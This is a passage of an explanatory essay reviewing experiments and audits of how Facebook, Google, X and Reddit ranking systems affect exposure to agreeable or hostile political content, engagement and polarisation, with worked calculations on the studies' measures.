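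One of them, Messing, has since accepted part of the criticism. He writes in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the claim that individual choice mattered more than algorithms left out the systems that recommend friends, which help determine whose posts a user can see. The claim also did not account for how strongly an interface shapes what people click. The measurements are from 2014, so they are mainly of historical interest, but most later studies have kept the method of comparing stages.

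A user may rarely see posts from the other side's newspapers simply because she doesn't follow any. To account for this, the economist Ro'ee Levy ran a field experiment, published in 2021, in which he randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative outlets and then looked at what Facebook showed those who subscribed. Facebook was less likely to show people posts from an outlet that opposed their politics, even when they had subscribed to it. If our user had subscribed to the council's newsletter, she would have received fewer of its posts than a supporter of the council who also subscribed. We would expect this if the model had learned that people like her tend to ignore such posts.

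The largest study covers 208 million American Facebook users during the 2020 election. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) compared all the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds, the news that appeared after ranking, and the news people engaged with. Segregation between liberals and conservatives was high and rose at each stage. On its face, this supports the whole chain, in which ranking adds some segregation and users' own choices add more.

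Messing disputes that ranking added any. The measure of segregation comes from the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro, and can be written as:

segregation = C − L

Here C is the average conservative share of the audience for the items that conservatives see, and L is the same average for the items that liberals see. If everyone sees the same items, C and L are equal and the measure is 0. If conservatives and liberals see no items in common, it is 1. González-Bailón and colleagues calculated the measure twice, counting either websites or single stories as items, and it rose after ranking only when they counted websites.

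Suppose a town has equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, and every news story has an audience that is 80 per cent from one side. Then C is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, L is 0.32, and segregation by story, C − L, is 0.36. Suppose also that half of all views go to a video site that hosts equal numbers of stories for each side, and the other half go to sites that each carry only one side's stories. The video site's overall audience is evenly mixed, so it contributes nothing to segregation by website, which is only 0.18. If the ranking system then cuts the video site's share of views to a fifth, perhaps because its clips load slowly, segregation by website rises to 0.29, while segregation by story stays at 0.36. A researcher who measured only by website would report that ranking had divided the town, even though nobody's feed had become more one-sided.

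Messing co-wrote the 2015 study and used to work at Facebook, so he has a stake in the answer, though he also says Meta is wrong to claim that this research cleared its algorithms. He seems to be right on the narrow point about measurement. González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that counting by website likely understates how segregated online news is, and they note that the difference between the news people could have seen and the news they engaged with also appears only when counting by website.

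An average effect of zero can hide opposing effects. When the researchers looked only at links shared by friends and pages, ranking slightly increased segregation by story, which is consistent with Levy's finding about subscriptions. In Facebook groups, ranking reduced segregation. Ranking also seems to have shown both liberals and conservatives more liberal content than their contacts had shared, which looks like a filter bubble for liberals but the reverse for conservatives. Messing suspects that conservative content more often broke Facebook's rules, or came close enough for Facebook to demote it. If so, some of the apparent agreement in liberals' feeds came from moderation rather than from a model of their preferences.

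Messing reports that, in an experiment from the same 2020 project, people with a ranked feed saw proportionally more from both like-minded and opposing sources than people with a chronological feed, and proportionally less from moderate or mixed sources. These figures cover everything the sources posted, including non-political content such as holiday pictures. For political content alone, ranking reduced what people saw from like-minded sources.

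Taken together, the Facebook studies suggest that ranking favoured agreement in some parts of the feed, such as posts from news outlets, but not by enough to explain how divided its audiences were. They can't say how much the company's other systems contributed by suggesting friends, pages and groups. (Audits of YouTube run into measurement problems of their own.)

### What Google shows and what people read

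Search might favour agreement less than feeds do, because people arrive with a question that Google has to answer. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), a preprint of a study that Nature published in 2023, tested this around the American elections of 2018 and 2020. The researchers compared how partisan the news was in the results Google showed each participant, the results the participant followed, and the news the participant engaged with overall.

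On average, people engaged with more news that matched their political identity than Google's results showed them. The study found a similar pattern for unreliable news. Strong Republicans engaged with more of it than strong Democrats did, but Google did not show them more. Partisans who read more news from their own side also tended to read more unreliable news, but this link did not appear in their Google results.

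If Google had learned to cater to people's partisanship, its results should have looked more like their browsing. The results might still have tilted somewhat towards each person's views, because they were compared with that person's own browsing, not with results for someone Google knew nothing about. *Novelty in News Search*, a review of search engine audits, concludes that fears of filter bubbles from personalised search are overstated, and that search can increase the variety of news sources people use.

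### Getting the answer one asked for

A search engine can also confirm what people believe without knowing anything about them, because their queries may already contain the belief. Our user types "council wasted money on bridge" and her neighbour types "benefits of new bridge". The engine would show them both the same results for the same query. Because they typed different words, each gets the pages that best match her own wording and reads evidence for what she already thought.

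Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this idea in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics and what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypotheses rated which way each query leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 per cent of the queries leaned one way, and on every topic people's queries tended to lean towards what they already believed.

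To see whether the queries mattered, the researchers assigned people at random to search for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Random assignment meant that the two groups should have held similar beliefs at the start. Afterwards their beliefs differed in the direction of the phrase on all six topics:

| Topic | Queries that leaned one way | Correlation of query with prior belief | Gap in beliefs after opposite searches | Largest average push |
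|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.12 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The gaps are in standard deviations. The last column is a rough calculation, not a result from the studies. It assumes that a one-sided query moves the searcher by half the gap, and that every one-sided query leans the way the searcher already believed. For nuclear energy that gives 0.17 × 1.39/2, or about 0.12 standard deviations. Someone who types a one-sided query may come away with noticeably different beliefs, but most people don't type one, so the average effect of a single search is small. The effect could add up for a person who words every search on a subject the same way.

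Leung and Urminsky also tested whether participants had guessed what the experimenters wanted from the phrase they had to type. They told 251 people that they were seeing results for a search about the benefits of caffeine, its risks, or both, but showed everyone the same balanced results. The three groups' beliefs did not differ, so the content of the results must have caused the earlier gaps.

In another check, 674 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and typed their own query. The researchers' search engine secretly replaced it with a search for either the item's health benefits or its health risks. People shown results about benefits rated the item healthier than those shown results about risks (4.30 versus 3.62). (The article gives the effect size as 1.97 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.35, so 1.97 is probably the standard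 deviation of the ratings.) Both groups found the results equally useful and relevant, so measuring user satisfaction would not have shown that anything was missing.

Very few of these participants were looking for reassurance. In a similar study of food and drink, only 8 per cent said they had worded their query to confirm their beliefs, and the correlation between belief and query barely changed when the researchers left those people out. This is the unmotivated kind of confirmation bias that Peter Wason found with his number triplets. The effect also occurred outside Google, when the team showed people answers from ChatGPT 3.5 to the opposite phrases. Beliefs again moved with the phrase, by about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers explicitly acknowledged the other view.

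The same habit shows up in political searches outside the laboratory. Between the November 2020 presidential election and the inauguration, people in states with a higher Republican vote were more likely to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than the same phrases about Joe Biden. The correlation across states was 0.53. Because this compares states rather than individuals, it can't show which voters made which searches, and some people may have searched for "Trump won" to rebut it.

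Asking users to correct for their own narrow searches helped only a little, but changing the results worked better. People were more willing to update their beliefs when Leung and Urminsky's own search engine and chatbot returned broader information. This suggests that participants were not ignoring whatever contradicted them, since broader results could not have changed their minds otherwise. But these tests covered caffeine and how thinking abilities change with age, topics that few people tie to their identity. Leung and Urminsky expect broader results to have less effect where people actively resist changing their minds.

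In other experiments, search did not reliably confirm what people thought. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* studied misinformation connected with Koreans living in Japan. Searching online reduced false beliefs on average, most of all among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to search for support for it. The search results may have contained enough corrections that people looking for support could not avoid them. Searching also made participants feel more negatively towards Koreans.

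*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* found that searching made people more likely to believe both false and true stories. In its first study, searching raised the probability of rating a false or misleading story as true by 5.7 percentage points, and of rating a true story as true by 7.2. This looks more like a general increase in the credibility of anything people look up than a shift towards stories that favour their own side.

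People also differ in how they handle results that contradict their beliefs. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* compared a neutral group with two groups biased about a health topic. In one biased group, people with low health literacy scores opened contradictory pages less often than neutral searchers, while people with high scores opened them more often. The other biased group browsed much like the neutral one, and nobody's beliefs changed much. Search is most likely to confirm a belief, then, when the query is one-sided, many pages match it, and the searcher looks no further than the top results.

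### A feed that clashes with its users

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that X's feed leans away from agreement. The researchers recruited 715 active US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each user completed a survey about personal values and installed a browser extension that collected posts from their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks.

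The survey used a psychological scheme of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. The researchers trained a language model on human judgements to label which of these values each post expressed. They then estimated how much more or less likely a post from an account the user followed was to reach the For You feed if it expressed a given value. The comparison leaves out posts from accounts that users didn't follow, which also appear in For You.

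X amplified posts about obeying rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. To see whether this suited the users, the researchers compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking of values in the posts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. These were the averages:

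| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | no difference by party | no difference by party | 0.302 |
| What X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 | −0.150 |
| What users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 | |
| What X amplified, in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 | |

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, consistent with the self-selection studies. X then tended to pick whichever of those accounts' posts fitted the users' values less well. Users thought the feed suited them better than it did, though Democrats were more sceptical of it than Republicans were.

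The correlation of −0.150 for Democrats is weak, since the order of one list accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the order of the other. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in the original study and slightly positive in the preregistered replication. The safest conclusion is that X's ranking weakly conflicted with Democrats' stated values and was roughly neutral towards Republicans'.

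A related study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compared feeds ranked by engagement with the same feeds ranked by values that users had chosen, and found almost no relationship between the two rankings. The average correlation, measured with Kendall's tau, was 0.06. This means the rankings would agree on the order of two randomly chosen posts about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

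Values also differ from political beliefs. A Democrat who cares little for tradition may still agree with a post that praises a traditional festival, and a post about caring for others may promote a policy she opposes. The study therefore tests whether X favours posts that express users' values, which is close to, but not the same as, testing whether it favours posts they agree with.

### Likes, reposts and replies

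Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what users did over the following 24 hours. Likes and reposts tended to go to posts that matched people's values. The correlation was 0.254 for likes and 0.408 for reposts among Democrats, and 0.222 and 0.284 among Republicans. Replies matched people's values less well in both parties, with correlations of −0.070 among Democrats and 0.056 among Republicans, so only Democrats' replies leaned towards disagreement.

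Some accounts of the study are broader. Stanford HAI reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but likes and reposts show the opposite, and only 6.8 per cent of the recorded interactions were replies. Epstein and colleagues argue that replies mattered so much because X weighted them heavily, up to 27 times as much as likes in the formula it published in 2023.

The weights make a large difference to what counts. Suppose, for simplicity, that every interaction other than a reply is a like, and average the correlations for the two according to how much each contributes to the weighted total:

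| Weight of a reply, relative to a like | Replies' share of the weighted total | Average match with values, Democrats | Average match with values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 42% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 27 | 66% | 0.04 | 0.11 |

If replies and likes had equal weight, the system would reward agreement about equally for both parties. When a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, the rare replies outweigh all the likes, and most of the reward for agreement disappears for Democrats while about half remains for Republicans. A platform could therefore produce this sort of partisan gap without any information about party, through the weight it gives replies.

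Even at 27 to 1, the calculation gives neither party a negative average, yet X's ranking correlated negatively with Democrats' values (−0.229). Averaging correlations only roughly approximates a ranking system, which responds to how much each prediction varies between posts, so replies could affect the ranking more than the calculation suggests. Something else may also have contributed to the negative correlation.

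Other users' behaviour is one possible explanation. According to Epstein and colleagues, the posts that attracted the most engagement across X expressed values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'. A model that learned from this could have promoted such posts to Democrats regardless of what they replied to. Nature Asia (2026), summarising a separate experiment, reports that X's algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists while demoting traditional news outlets. Much of the pattern may also have been the same for everyone. Epstein and colleagues seem to have estimated how strongly X amplified each value across users, not for each person. If X was promoting tradition and demoting care in every feed, people who cared most about others would see posts that clashed with their values even if the system had learned nothing about what provoked them.

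The sample of behaviour is also small, at 961 labelled interactions by 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those were replies, the contrast between replies and likes rests on about 65 replies, and the difference between the parties rests on fewer than that for each party. The study is observational, and nobody changed the reply weight to see whether the clash went away. In an article for the website Stuff, the researchers call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun", but in their paper they say that future work must test the mechanism causally. Epstein declined to speculate to 404 Media about why the effect was stronger for Democrats. They may see more content they object to, or may be readier to argue with it.

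The proposed explanation still fits other evidence. The experiments with political advertisements, which did assign the content people saw, also found that people comment more on posts that oppose their views. They click on such posts more too, so clicks as well as replies can reward provocation. But people mostly repost what they agree with, perhaps because a repost appears to their own followers under their name.

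Whether a feed shows people posts they agree with or posts that provoke them depends mainly on which behaviour the platform weights most heavily. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that ranking systems learn to confirm what people believe. Suppose a user likes posts that criticise the local council and replies to posts that defend it. A system that gives the most weight to likes or reposts will show her more criticism, while one that gives the most weight to replies may fill her feed with posts defending the council, especially those that irritate her most. Confirmation bias can cause both behaviours, since people often look for flaws in whatever contradicts their beliefs.

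For the same reason, a platform can't remove the problem just by changing how it weights replies. X has since changed its weighting to boost predicted replies to friends' posts, according to its former head of product, quoted by 404 Media. Epstein told the same outlet that feeds built around people's values could become "value echo chambers". Similarly, when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, fewer tweets from the opposing side remained. To avoid both flattering and provoking users, a ranking system would probably need to distinguish replies written to learn something from replies written to win an argument, and none of the signals in these studies does that.

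## What happens when the ranking is changed

Most of the evidence so far compares existing feeds without changing them, which leaves some doubt about causes. If our user's feed is full of complaints about the council, the ranking may have put them there, or she may have looked for them and the ranking adjusted to her behaviour. An experiment can settle this by changing the ranking for randomly chosen people and leaving everyone else's alone. If ranking by engagement causes the tilt, people with the changed ranking should see different posts. If the tilt increases engagement, they should also use the platform less, and if it affects how people think and feel, their survey answers should change.

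Researchers have now changed the ranking in several experiments. They found large changes in what people saw, smaller changes in how much they used the platform, and very small or no changes in most political attitudes.

### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Over three months, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The political content of users' feeds changed substantially, but Guess and colleagues detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation, as *The political effects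 of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) notes.

The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook's chronological feed and by 20 per cent on Instagram's. Even if people on Facebook saw a fifth fewer posts, in line with the fall in time spent, they would have seen about a third more from untrustworthy sources (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36). Similarly, among users Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016, the share of viewed tweets that were "marginally abusive" was about 8 per cent higher.

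These results are less puzzling given that platforms don't rank by engagement alone. Jonathan Stray, who worked on the summary by Cunningham and colleagues, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that nobody had done so since about 2014 or 2015. Facebook's ranked feed also used quality scores, such as predictions that a post was clickbait. Switching to a chronological feed removes those scores along with the engagement predictions, so the experiment can't show what the engagement predictions did alone.

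Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook had taken emergency measures around the election while the experiment was running. If those measures kept unreliable sources out of the ranked feed, the comparison would make Facebook's ordinary ranking look better than it was. The experiment would still be a fair measure of what happened in those months, but a poorer guide to months without such measures.

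Another of the Meta experiments bears more directly on confirmation bias. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues had Facebook show people less from sources that shared their politics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists this study among several Meta experiments that found no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. If agreeable posts were what made people dislike the other side, seeing fewer of them should have reduced that dislike.

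### Turning it on

People who leave a ranked feed have usually used it for years and may follow accounts they found through it. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Among the 4,965 Americans who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it, and surveyed them again after about seven weeks.

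A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in X's algorithmic feed and in its chronological feed. The algorithm favoured popular posts. Those in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from entertainment accounts were 9.1 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 5.9 points more common. Posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common. Conservative posts were 2.9 points more common, and liberal posts 1.0 point more common.

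These are the effects on people, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | From chronological to algorithmic | From algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
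| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarisation, the extent to which people feel more warmly towards their own party than towards the other, didn't change, but opinions on current issues did when people started using the algorithm. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched to it called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects.

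A small sample can't explain why switching the ranking off had no detectable effect, because that part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other. The reported p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for the effect on all views combined, which excludes anything close to a full reversal of the 0.12 shift in the other part.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. If they went back to the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. The reported proportions imply a rise from about 15 to 24 per cent. This estimate comes from a small group and is imprecise, but it suggests that an algorithm can change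 the list of accounts a person follows more than it changes any one day's feed.

Our user might follow a stranger who posts daily about council waste because the algorithm showed him to her. If she then turns the algorithm off, she will still see his posts because she follows him. A researcher who started the experiment at that point would find that turning the algorithm off had not changed her views, and might wrongly conclude that it had never affected them.

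Another possible explanation is that people on the chronological feed, who had actively chosen it, react differently to the same posts. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

The experiment gives mixed evidence about the role of confirmation bias. X showed both sides more posts from activists who agreed with them, but it also raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. Any shift in opinion seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. They may have been more willing to believe claims that suited them, or they may just have seen far more of those claims, since more than half of the political posts in their feeds were conservative.

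### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in so many ways that a change in attitudes could have several causes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, kept X's ranking and moved only hostile political posts. They recruited 1,256 American users in July and August 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about 10.6 per cent of what participants saw before the experiment.

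After three days without changes, the researchers spent a week either pushing hostile posts far down the feed or adding more of them. Compared with separate control groups, people saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts in the first version and 23 per cent more in the second.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. While scrolling, the first group also reported less anger (by 5.1 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 3.7), and the second group reported increases of about the same size in both. Calm and excitement didn't change. In the survey after the experiment, the differences in emotion were no longer significant.

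Removing hostile posts and adding them shifted feelings by similar amounts, although the removal took away almost 10 percentage points of the feed and the addition put in only about 2.5. This suggests that adding a hostile post has a much larger effect than removing one, but the confidence intervals are so wide that the effect per post could have been the same. The added posts also matched the participant's own politics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hostility from the effect of agreement.

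Participants knew that the extension might alter their feeds, which could have influenced their answers. But 74 per cent said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Participants who didn't know which treatment they had received would have found it hard to give the answers it was supposed to produce.

This is good evidence that hostile political posts make people angrier for a while and colder towards the other side. It isn't direct evidence that engagement-based ranking selects those posts. In the study, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. X's ranking could therefore fill a feed with hostile posts just by favouring politics, although the Twitter audit found extra anger among political tweets too.

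### Six months with five other rankings

Stray and colleagues tested whether such changes last. Their experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and covered Facebook, X and Reddit at once. They assigned 9,386 people who used these sites on a desktop computer either to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
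- The second did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both parties to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

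The rankings changed the feeds substantially. The first two moved the average post by about 30 per cent of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. But affective polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, averaged over the five rankings. If polarisation is normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the treated groups would be less polarised than one from the control group about 50.8 per cent of the time.

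The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, as they became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. American polarisation has risen by an average of only about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues make a small change sound large when they compare it with two and a half years of that rise.

The result could also be due to chance. The researchers had named ten primary outcomes in advance, and with ten independent tests there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 even if the rankings had no effect. They report the fall in polarisation only as p < 0.05. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and other experiments have found effects of similar size. In Ro'ee Levy's Facebook experiment, for example, people subscribed to news outlets from the other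 political side, and the gap narrowed by about one degree.

Only two rankings had statistically significant effects on polarisation. One added news (−0.044), and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones (−0.042). Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, but its result did not differ significantly from that of promotion and demotion combined, so the comparison does not show that demotion made the difference.

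The experiment found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. Demoting hostile posts produced no significant decline.

This is a problem for anyone who judges a feed by whether people like it. For these reports, people were asked, among other things, whether they had seen anything they considered bad for the world, so a story about a war would count against a feed even if the reader was glad to have read it. Posts that contradict what people believe can also be unpleasant. A ranking that works against confirmation bias may therefore make people fairer to their opponents but less content with their feeds, while one that removes hostility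 seems to avoid that trade-off.

### What a platform gains

If a platform profits from negativity bias or confirmation bias, a ranking that stops serving the bias should cost it something. Combining the experiments above with older company tests collected by Cunningham and colleagues gives the following picture:

| Change | Where and when | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly chronological feed | Facebook, test in documents from 2018 | 3% less time after 10 days, and still falling |
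| Chronological feed | Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time over three months |
| Chronological feed | Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time over three months |
| Chronological feed | Twitter, from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |
| Algorithm switched off | X, 2023 | No significant change in engagement |
| Five alternative rankings, averaged | Facebook, 2024–25 | About 22 seconds less per day |
| Five alternative rankings, averaged | Reddit, 2024–25 | About 12 seconds less per day |
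| Five alternative rankings, averaged | X, 2024–25 | About 19 seconds more per day |

Giving up ranking altogether usually reduces use of a platform substantially. Changing what the ranking favours seems to reduce it very little, and on X the alternatives even increased it. If hostile or one-sided posts accounted for most of the use that platforms gain from ranking, the alternative rankings should have reduced use far more. A ranked feed also shows people things they want for other reasons. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, X's algorithm increased entertainment posts by more than twice as much as political ones.

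The title of Stray and colleagues' paper describes reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is a little generous because time spent fell on two of the three platforms. X was the exception, and the team writes in a Prosocial Ranking Challenge blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it doesn't know why. It reasonably concludes that one can't assume platforms have already found the ranking that is best for business. Of the five alternative rankings, the one with posts meant to appeal to both parties significantly reduced time on X, while the other four appeared to increase it.

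Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is harder to read on this point. The 2024 version reports no significant effects on engagement, but all four differences in rates of liking and resharing pointed towards hostility being good for engagement:

| Version of the experiment | Liked, control group | Liked, changed feed | Reshared, control group | Reshared, changed feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 4.96% | 4.15% | 0.74% | 0.46% |
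| More hostile posts | 4.48% | 5.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |

With samples this size, a platform could lose a sixth of its likes without the test detecting it. The study appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Press accounts of that version report that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes (The Decoder, *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*), but liked or otherwise engaged with a slightly higher proportion of the posts they did see (ScienceBlog). The earlier version shows the opposite effect on that proportion. The loss of time is therefore plausible, but the effect on how readily people engaged with the posts they saw remains unclear.

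Stray and colleagues cite a separate field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2022), as causal evidence that toxic posts do receive more engagement. A company that runs its own tests on millions of people would notice losses in engagement too small for academics to detect, and might care about them.

### Short tests and long ones

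The measured effect of a ranking change also depends on how long a company waits. Facebook once removed many of the quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. The biggest effect came from no longer demoting clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, this group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active.

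YouTube found the same pattern in reverse when it demoted videos that its software classed as trashy or tabloid-like. Viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically decide whether to launch a feature after a one- or two-week experiment. In a test that short, Facebook's quality scores might have looked like a mistake, and YouTube might have brought the trashy videos back. A company that wanted its users to stay for years could still choose a feed that drove them away, because they would leave after the test had ended.

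This fits Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, in which a person who stays too long on each visit eventually stops visiting, but it doesn't prove the model. People may have tired of clickbait for other reasons, such as learning that the articles were worse than their headlines suggested. Both results also concern low-quality content in general rather than bad news or posts that agree with the reader.

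The tests narrow down what a platform could gain from a bias. Extra clicks are easy to measure and may well come from a bias, while the habit of returning seems to depend more on whether people got something worthwhile. So a bias can help a system whose objective is measured in clicks per week without helping one whose objective is measured in users per year.

### Ranking by what people say they want

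Platforms have also added people's stated preferences to the ranking objective. They ask a random sample of users about particular posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict how everybody else would answer. The prediction becomes another term in the weighted sum. At the workshop on which Cunningham and colleagues based their summary, five of the seven platforms said they were already using such surveys.

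Facebook's own tests suggest that changing what a ranking system optimises for changes what people see. In 2020 it began a 15-day test in which the ranking of political posts also took into account whether users were likely to say a post was worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. By 2022 it had also tried predicting when a user would press the small cross that dismisses a post. Doing so cut the spread of "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent and raised the share of posts people called worth their time by 3.3 per cent. Because the rest of the ranking stayed in place, these tests isolate the effect of the objective better than a switch to a chronological feed does. However, the results come from leaked internal documents, and outsiders can't check how Facebook defined inflammatory content.

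Several platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their models of survey answers was associated with higher user retention, but not all such models were. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this link.

Predicting the answers is also difficult. One platform put the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers at about 0.2. If a platform knew everyone's answers, the best 10 of 1,000 posts would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, as calculated earlier. With a correlation of 0.2, the 10 posts with the highest predicted answers would average only a fifth of that, about 0.5. The best 10 of just 20 posts would average 0.8, and Milli and colleagues had roughly that choice when they re-ranked tweets by participants' real answers. A large platform could therefore choose from far more posts and still produce a less satisfying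 feed than the experiment did. The survey answers contain some noise, so the predictions may match people's settled preferences a little better than 0.2 suggests.

The wording of the question also matters. Workshop participants had often found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" quite differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Models trained on answers to these two questions would rank posts differently, and neither answer obviously reflects the person's true preference.

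Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their values instead of about posts. In one experiment, with 141 participants, they took each person's values from a questionnaire. In another, with 250, people adjusted controls for values such as caring or achievement and saw their own X feed rearranged to match. The researchers then showed each person the new feed beside the original without saying which was which. People could tell them apart, though less easily when they had combined several values.

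That result is useful because a control with no visible effect would be pointless. It doesn't show whether people would enjoy such a feed for months or come back to it more often. Many people may also never use the controls. Most platforms at the workshop said only a few per cent of their users touched any setting that affects ranking, apart from following accounts. One had increased use as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find. Unless a platform does something similar, the default ranking will determine what nearly everyone sees, including people whose stated values clash with it, as X's ranking did for Democrats in 2024.

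### Why feeds change more than opinions

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations, even after one to six months. The simplest explanation is that a feed is a small part of what shapes people's politics. Our user's views also depend on her family, her job, her newspaper and the potholes in her road. If hostile posts make up a tenth of one of her feeds, removing them leaves most of her reasons for disliking the council in place.

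Some attitudes are also harder to shift than others. Few people change their party within a few months, but many have no firm view of a recent news story. This would explain why X's algorithm changed opinions about investigations and a war without affecting partisanship. Researchers who measured only polarisation would have missed this effect. The Meta experiments did measure other attitudes, but the one that compared the two kinds of feed only tested the effect of switching the algorithm off.

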